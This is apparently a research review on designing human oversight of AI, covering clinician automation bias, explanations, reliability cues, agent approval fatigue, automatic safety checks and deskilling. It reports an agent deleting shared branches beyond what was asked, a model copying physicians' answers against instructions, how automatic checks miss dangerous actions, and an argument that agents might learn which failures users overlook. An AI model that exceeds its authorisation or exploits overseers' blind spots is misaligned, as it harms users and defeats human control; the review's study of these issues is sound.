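Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the same two orders with a capable AI and no planted errors. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. The physician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI could then produce a table of their agreements and disagreements, with comments on each diagnosis, and the physician could discuss the table with the AI before giving a final answer.

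Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing it. The AI alone scored 87%, so both orders achieved augmentation but not complementarity. The difference between the two final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the analysis first). But physicians who saw the analysis first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

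This fits the review of 52 clinical studies described earlier, in which clinicians gained more from seeing the case and the AI's output together. If the AI is more accurate than the physician, a design that makes her defer to it more will usually raise her score. The same design could do harm when the AI is less accurate than she is or is malfunctioning.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer took 57 seconds longer on cases that lasted ten or eleven minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

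In the trial, the language model also appeared to copy physicians' diagnoses when asked for a second opinion, despite instructions to disregard them. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. A physician may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Designers can prevent the copying by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answers.

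A third study is often cited in favour of judging before seeing the AI's answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders on 623 lay people, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians, who had to name a wider range of skin diseases. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it".

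The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they misdiagnosed every image that the AI misdiagnosed, and each participant saw only two or three such images. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. A physician who saw two such images and ignored the AI would therefore get both wrong, and count as deferential, about 78% of the time.

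This flaw affects both orders equally, so a difference between them could still reflect a real effect of order. The largest difference was 19 percentage points, among physicians who saw written explanations from a language model. But the study divided its physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 people in each, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. Among lay people, the share was 8.4 points higher when the AI's answer came first, but after adjustment for differences between participants, this could be due to chance.

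Together, these trials give little support to the idea that judging before seeing the AI's answer makes final decisions more accurate. A better reason to have people judge first is that it records what they think unaided. It may also preserve their ability to judge without the AI, which a later section considers. An organisation can get much of the record by requiring people to judge first on only a random sample of cases. If judging first adds 90 seconds to a case, requiring it on a tenth of cases adds nine seconds per case on average.

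### Showing the answer only on request

Hiding the AI's answer until the user clicks a button is a milder form of cognitive forcing. It saves reading time on easy cases and avoids a reaction that Buçinca and colleagues mention, in which people resist advice because they did not ask for it.

Letting professionals choose whether to consult the AI is weak protection against wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that in a trial of physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI, about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT, and planted errors still did harm.

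A button also works only if people know when they need help. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer, like the overconfident fact-checkers described earlier, has no reason to press the button, so the AI can't correct the mistake.

### Telling people which answers to doubt

A reliability cue indicates how likely a particular answer is to be right. It can direct a reviewer's effort to the cases that need it, whereas cognitive forcing requires the same effort on every case.

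In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a cue on 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a numerical rating of the recommendation and a traffic-light signal.

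The light's colour depends on the average of the confidence ratings that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) give the recommendation, according to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. The researchers used several models because any one of them may be badly calibrated.

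Physicians with the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different AI models. It is the most encouraging result for any design in this section, but the interval is wide and the true benefit could be quite small. We also can't tell from this trial how much of the gain came from the light and how much from the accuracy notice. Showing three colours instead of exact figures probably makes little difference, since rounded probabilities worked about as well as precise ones in the fact-checking experiment.

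The planted errors may have made the cue look better than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the models were rating mistakes they had not made. In practice, GPT-5.1 would supply one of the three ratings of its own recommendation, and it may rate its own real errors highly. The other two models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. The cue would then be most likely to be wrong when the recommendation is wrong.

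A cue that misses too many errors can be worse than none. Suppose that 100 of an AI's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a reviewer who checks everything with equal care catches 60 of them. With a cue, she checks only the answers it flags, and catches 90% of the errors among those. (These numbers are invented.)

| Errors that the cue flags | Errors that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72 |
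| 67 of 100 | 60 |
| 50 of 100 | 45 |

If the cue flags fewer than two-thirds of the errors, she catches fewer errors than she did without it, though she saves time. An organisation should therefore test a cue on errors that its own AI has made. It should also expect the cue to do badly on unfamiliar cases, where the models may all give wrong answers with high confidence.

### Why a good explanation can make things worse

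An explanation is supposed to let the reader see where the AI's reasoning fails. For this to work, wrong answers must come with less convincing explanations than right ones. Let $p_R$ be the probability that the AI gives a convincing explanation when it is right, and $p_W$ the probability that it does so when it is wrong. For a reader who finds the explanation convincing,

$$\text{odds that the AI is right} = \text{odds before reading} \times \frac{p_R}{p_W}.$$

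Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanations are convincing for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise the reader's confidence from 80% to just under 81%. The reader may become far more confident than that, almost as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

The lay people in the study by Xu and colleagues seem to have reacted this way. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw an AI's verdict on a mole in one of four formats.

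| What they saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The written explanation did better overall because the AI was right on ten of every twelve images. By these figures, it beats the bare verdict whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The written explanation may therefore suit an organisation that wants better average accuracy, but it is a poor choice for one that relies on people to catch the AI's errors.

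The language model had to justify a diagnosis that another AI had already made. When that AI wrongly diagnosed melanoma, the language model described an unusual but harmless mole in terms used for melanoma, pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. It rarely invented features, but it often cited ambiguous ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that viewers have to interpret a heat map themselves, whereas fluent prose gives them a complete explanation, and that a phrase such as "irregular border" may make people see one.

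An explanation can also sound reasonable without accurately describing how the AI reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that inaccurate explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide the ways a model fails. A reviewer who finds no flaw in such an explanation has not checked the reasoning behind the answer.

Xu and colleagues found that wrong AI answers barely changed physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. This is weak evidence that professionals resist wrong answers, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help and had little accuracy to lose. Better evidence is that medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best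 with the AI's prediction alone, though their advantage over clinicians who also had a written explanation could be due to chance.

Two other studies of specialists support showing explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants were more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone, and the benefit did not depend on their experience. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with images and compared three formats of GPT-4 advice with no AI.

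| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The last column covers cases in which the explanation was wrong too.)

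Only the step-by-step format produced a statistically significant gain over no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians spot errors. Their figures support this when the step-by-step format is compared with the list of five, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers in those two formats.

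Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its own diagnoses more accurate. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared when the analysis included only cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format. But that restriction excludes many informative cases, and a separate analysis that adjusted for advice quality still favoured step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 alone outperformed all the groups of radiologists.

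The list of five diagnoses produced poor results even though it resembles good clinical practice, which encourages doctors to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list falsely appears complete, so doctors stop looking for diagnoses that aren't on it.

### Offering evidence instead of a verdict

A designer can show users the evidence itself as well as the AI's explanation of it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 lay people to review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Four of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two documents that the AI had used, then either accept the verdict or ask for more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage.

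Participants named the evidence as a basis for their decision in 68% of cases, more often than anything else. Almost everyone opened at least some of it, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies where the AI linked to outside pages, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. A document that opens beside the claim takes less effort to check, which may explain much of the difference.

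Explanations reduced this checking. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Yet all three groups accepted wrong verdicts about equally often: 36% without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence kept the explanations from causing overreliance. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it.

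The researchers first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true. In a pilot, participants concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit of five minutes per claim. The pilot may be the more useful finding for an organisation. If the relevant evidence is short and easy to read, a system that finds it may already provide most of the benefit, and adding a verdict mainly creates a risk of anchoring.

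For some decisions, an AI cannot reliably give a verdict. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must balance fluids against drugs that raise blood pressure, and the guidelines do not specify the best choice for each patient. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built several displays for this decision from eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and the predicted risk under the plan the doctor selected. Some displays also recommended a plan.

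Twenty-five physicians thought aloud while using the tools. The information affected their reasoning in different ways, for example by helping to resolve a contradiction in the case or by prompting them to consider an alternative. They valued information that was new to them and relevant to the decision. Such information would address a common complaint about medical alerts, which often repeat what experts have already noticed. But the study examined only physicians' reasoning and opinions, so it gives no reason yet to believe that patients would get better treatment.

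A system that leaves out the verdict still influences the decision through the evidence it selects. A caseworker who sees only three documents from a claimant's file depends on the AI having picked the right ones, and she can't detect a missing letter by reading the others closely. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study wanted to know where the evidence came from, which the researchers had deliberately hidden, and some treated the presence of statistics as a sign of a good source.

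### Comparing the options

The best choice depends on whether the AI or the reviewer is more accurate and on what the organisation wants from its reviewers. Showing a strong AI's answer early is fast and tends to raise average scores. An organisation that keeps people to catch the AI's failures has more reason to require independent judgements, make evidence accessible and use a well-tested cue. It can combine these, for instance by putting the source documents beside every answer and requiring reviewers to judge a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer.

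| Option | Possible benefit | Time cost | Evidence | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | Makes full use of a strong AI | Lowest of the two orders tested | 85% against 82% for judging first, which could be chance (Everett and colleagues) | The AI is wrong and the person has formed no view of their own |
| Person judges first | Keeps a record of unaided judgement | About 1 to 1.5 minutes on a ten-minute case | Less overreliance among lay people (Buçinca and colleagues); no help to physicians with a failing AI (Schlicker and colleagues) | The person trusts the AI more than themselves, or the AI copies their answer |
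| Answer on request | Fewer interruptions | None unless the person asks | About 70% of physicians asked in a trial where wrong advice still did harm (NEJM Clinician) | The person is confidently wrong and does not ask |
| Reliability cue | Directs checking to doubtful answers | Little to read, but flagged cases take longer | A gain of 7.6 points in one trial (Qazi and colleagues) | The cue misses the AI's real errors |
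| Explanation | More acceptance of right answers | About 190 words to read instead of 60 in the radiology experiment | Best format gained 12.2 points over no AI (Spitzer and colleagues); larger losses for lay people when the AI was wrong (Xu and colleagues) | Wrong answers come with equally convincing explanations |
| Evidence, with or without a verdict | Lets the person check the facts | Probably the highest, since someone must read it | People used it more than any other information (Warren and colleagues); effect on professional decisions unknown | The AI selects poor evidence or omits what matters |

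## Supervising AI systems that carry out many steps on their own

The designs in the last section assume that the AI gives an answer and a person then decides what to do with it. But an AI agent may take hundreds of steps between human decisions. A coding agent repairing a website reads files, runs commands, edits the program and reports that it has finished. A casework agent could collect a claimant's records, work out what she is owed and send her the decision. The supervisor has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what state the work is in, and step in before the harm is done. Someone good at judging single answers can still fail at any of these tasks.

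### Losing track of the system

Supervisors need situation awareness, the human-factors term for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. People can lose it even while they are watching. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. One possible cause, according to SA Technologies, the firm of human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, is that the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed, that angle means losing about 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times too fast. If so, the autopilot flew the descent the crew had entered, but the crew misunderstood what they had entered.

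Doing part of the work seems to help people keep track of it. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people ran a simulated control task with different parts automated. While the automation worked, they benefited most when it carried out the actions for them, as AI agents do. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered worse.

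A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a takeover fails. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself at night hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detects the woman but never recognises her as a pedestrian, and keeps changing its classification |
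| 1.2 seconds before | The system determines that a collision is imminent. A one-second delay begins, which Uber had built in because of false alarms |
| About 1 second before | The operator, who has been looking down, looks back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds before | The alarm sounds |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for anyone to act on it, so safety depended on her noticing the danger unprompted after many uneventful trips. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it seldom checked the recordings of its operators. The NTSB listed this poor supervision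 among the contributing causes.

### How long people can keep watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated their job with a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, about 12 times per half-hour according to Gizmodo. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes, by around 10 to 15%, and more slowly after that.

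Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, an interruption by telephone or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second pauses every five minutes greatly reduced missed signals and slow reactions.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while. Experiments from 1963 onwards gave conflicting evidence on the first two possibilities. Hemmerich and colleagues note that recent studies more consistently find reluctance and lapses of attention. One would also expect reluctance from the reviewer described earlier, because she has learned from working with a reliable AI that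 her doubts are usually wrong.

An agent's supervisor can read a log of its actions when she is fresh, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had to notice each double jump of the clock hand as it happened. But she may have less to keep her alert. The volunteers had about 24 signals an hour, and a coding agent may attempt nothing dangerous for weeks.

### What supervisors of agents actually do

Many people who supervise agents do not watch them work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, agreed on a plan with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely followed its work as it ran. One developer reported having to stop an agent and start again because correcting it midway did not get it back on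 track.

Reviewing the finished work was also hard, because the developers had not written the code and had to reread it after every correction. They took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan, or that the code was correct because it passed the tests.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people catch errors in an AI agent's code when it passes automatic tests. Thirty-six people used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the tests did not detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28% of cases in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 51% of cases in the second. In 79% of the cases where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence at 4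 or 5 out of 5.

Almost everyone checked something. The 71 attempts broke down like this:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the fault (two of them by other routes) | 28 |

The biggest loss was between the first two stages. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again could not reveal this fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Telling these participants to check more would therefore have done little good, since they needed to know what to check. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

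Seeing an obvious error may make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Better displays have so far made review quicker without making it clearly more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that searches the web. With the original display, people had to scroll through long records of its actions. The agent and its user got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test on 12 people, it helped them find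 errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. The test may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Users who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software and web searches. Casework is probably harder to supervise, because a caseworker cannot test a benefit decision the way a developer can run a program to see whether it works. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece about US government agencies, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets make routinely accepting AI output the rational choice for officials. He also reports that, in his own research, people who got direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more and later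 missed even obvious errors.

### Approval fatigue

If people do not watch an agent, its developer can have it stop and ask for permission. This involves them in the decision again, but too many requests can cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. They may disagree with plans more often than with commands, but they evidently read some of what they see.

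Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. An automatic check, in which another AI model judges each action, blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of that drop may reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest also got through the most requests.

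The testers worked in a practice environment, where a destructive command would have done them no harm, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic check standard. But the catch rate would have to rise far above 13.6% before approval requests became a serious safeguard.

The automatic check also blocked all but six of the 143 dangerous commands that testers rejected, so requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. In this experiment, human approval added about half a percentage point of protection but interrupted people for every routine command.

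#### An attention budget

Much of approval fatigue is a matter of arithmetic. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, Anthropic reports, or about four hours per working day. Suppose that the agent asks a developer for permission every two minutes, which makes 120 requests a day, and that a real review of each takes two minutes. She also has five finished pieces of work to review at ten minutes each, and one hour a day for all of this. (Apart from the four hours, these numbers are invented.)

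| What needs her approval | Minutes for requests | Minutes for finished work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action (120) | 240 | 50 | 290 |
| Only actions that are hard to undo (30) | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Only those that an automatic check also flags (5) | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Under the first arrangement, a developer who reviews the finished work properly has ten minutes left for 120 requests, or five seconds each. Training her to be more careful can't change that. Ten minutes is also not a generous allowance for reviewing a finished piece of work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the task involved only a single short function. People who fixed a hidden fault spent 10.8 minutes on it, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed the fault, though some of the extra time went on the repair.

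Some users also switch permission requests off themselves. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off all permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with no requests at all. An agent that asks too often may end up with no human check, even on the few actions that need one.

#### How experienced users supervise

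People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one human message and the next) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something needs correcting.

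That reading is plausible, but a higher rate of interruption is weak evidence of good supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how many harmful actions users caught or let through. Someone who approves each step also has less need to interrupt, because she can refuse a request instead. And people who reach 750 sessions may have supervised differently from the start.

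### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues build these difficulties into a broader argument in a position paper that reports no experiment. They argue that agents can act in too many ways for anyone to test them all beforehand, so people have to supervise them as they run. That requires concentration, knowledge of the work and an understanding of what the agent is doing. But they write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using agents gives people less practice at the work and leaves them approving a stream of requests, so they lose the abilities that supervision needs. This argument applies Bainbridge's irony to people who are both users and supervisors.

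The paper then describes a feedback loop that can arise without any developer intending it. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' reactions. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, and if the developer counts each approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend not to notice.

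The argument combines a decline in attention with a decline in skill, and the two call for different remedies. A break may help a supervisor who has clicked through 50 requests, but it will not restore the skill of one who has not written a program for a year. Mackworth's watches and Anthropic's experiment concern attention, and the next section examines evidence on skill. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

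They propose some two dozen remedies, two of them new. Here are the main ones, with the evidence for each. (Later sections cover unaided practice, planted errors and the tracking of review times.)

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's | Tested on single answers, with mixed results |
| Letting the user choose whether to see the AI's output | Tested on single answers; reduced overreliance among lay people |
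| Automatic checks before human review | Tested on coding agents; caught far more dangerous commands than people did |
| Enforced breaks | Tested in laboratory watches, where they worked |
| Asking approval only for certain actions | In commercial use; saves attention by simple arithmetic |
| Reviewing a finished unit of work as a whole | Proposal; people miss many faults in finished code, but nobody has shown that they do better step by step |
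| Questions at risky moments, such as what evidence would change the user's mind | Proposal for agents |
| Rotating staff between tasks and sharing long tasks among several people | Proposal for agents |
| Barring anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it | Proposal |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | New proposal |
| Tracking whether the agent's style changes as the reviewer tires | New proposal |

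Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The evidence on whether people adapt is mixed. Experienced users change how they supervise, and participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after seeing their results. But participants in that study who had more experience with agents found no more faults than the others.

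Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records are necessary, but reject the objection that these will solve the problem. They point out that a person needs attention and skill to use them, and that no display can cure the fatigue of a long session. The web-agent study supports their view, since its improved display saved time but did little for accuracy.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. The reply is that nobody has yet shown such reliability, and that training on people's approval can't produce it if the reviewers are worn out. Their approvals would first need checking against an independent measure of whether they were right.

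A harder challenge for them is that a machine may be better than a person at approving actions. Their remedies include automatic checks, but as a supplement to human review for properties that need no judgement. Anthropic's check involves judgement, such as whether the user's request covered the action, and in the experiment it left the human approver almost nothing to add. This is a good case for substitution on routine commands, but a weaker one for decisions that depend on knowledge missing from the agent's records, such as whether a claimant's landlord can be believed.

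### Designing approval points

Designers decide how much an agent may do alone, even when it is capable of more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes this point about autonomy in general. The practical task is to direct the supervisor's limited attention to where it can prevent the most harm.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of agent actions. The agent may freely read and search files. It may also edit files inside the user's project, because version-control software lets the user undo the edits. All other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to an automatic check. A benefits office could let an agent read files and draft letters on its own, but require approval before it sends a decision or stops a payment.

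A vaguely worded request can lead an agent to do more than the user intended. One user at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a program), and it issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Asking for a result does not authorise every way of achieving it, so an approval request should name exactly what the agent is about to delete, send or pay.

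Anthropic had its own AI model classify a sample of nearly a million agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that is roughly right, asking a person to approve only irreversible actions would eliminate most approval requests. But an action is reversible in practice only if someone notices the mistake in time. A developer can easily undo a faulty refund calculation on the day it is written, but not after a thousand customers have received the wrong bill. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that switching an agent off or rolling back its work may fail when the agent acts very fast or its actions cannot be undone.

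When an agent's work is reviewed in finished units, the reviewer can see whether related changes fit together, which is hard to judge from 40 separate requests. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. Working in small pieces also limits how much work is built on an early mistake. Review after the fact suits drafts and code, but comes too late for a letter the agent has already sent.

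An automatic check should not rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could win approval for a dangerous act. Human supervisors usually see the explanation first. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

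**Alarms.** Making a check more sensitive catches more dangerous actions but also stops more harmless ones. Anthropic's check has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that re-examines what the first flags. The next table applies the check's measured rates to 10,000 actions, assuming that 10 of them are dangerous.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
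| Share of dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| False alarms | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions caught | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1 in 92 | about 1 in 6 |

The second stage lets through one more dangerous action but removes about 800 false alarms. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each alarm, the first stage alone would take nearly 29 hours and the two stages together about an hour and a half. A reviewer who saw 91 false alarms for every real one would also soon learn to dismiss them, and could easily miss more than the one extra dangerous action that the first stage catches. Using the first stage alone would be better if a single miss were catastrophic and the organisation had enough people to investigate every alarm.

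Some alarms don't need to reach a person. When the check blocks an action, Claude Code directs the agent to look for a safer way, and prompts the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Uber's one-second delay was also meant to handle false alarms, but it used up nearly all the time left to respond. An agent avoids that problem if it waits for an answer before deleting a database.

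**Shifts and breaks.** The vigilance experiments suggest short pauses within a watch and a proper break after about half an hour, at least for someone who only monitors. For people who approve requests, a limit on the number of requests may make more sense than a time limit, since the testers' catch rate was so low after 50 requests. Nobody seems to have tested such a limit. A supervisor who takes over partway through a task does not know what the agent has done or why. An organisation that rotates its supervisors should therefore allow time for a handover, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, or change shifts between tasks.

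## Keeping the skills that oversight depends on

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. Experts can lose a skill when they get out of practice. A novice who has always had the AI's answer may never acquire it. An organisation can lose it once the people who knew how to do the work have left. A refresher course may help experts, but novices need to learn the skill from scratch, and the organisation may have nobody left to teach it.

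### Experts who get used to the AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tracked this rate at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. As part of a separate trial, the clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it once they were used to it.

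The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without the AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In examinations done with the AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was no higher than the rate before the clinics introduced it.

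The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. In January 2022, for example, Poland suspended its national screening programme. The clinics used the spare capacity to take patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, but the new patients may have differed in ways that the records don't show. If they had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen on AI days too. It does seem to have been lower on those days than before the AI arrived, though that difference could be due to chance.

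The fall also varied widely between clinics and between doctors. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if luck had inflated their starting figures. The rate dropped by 15.1 points among the five women doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 men. Deskilling doesn't obviously explain this gap, which could be due to chance.

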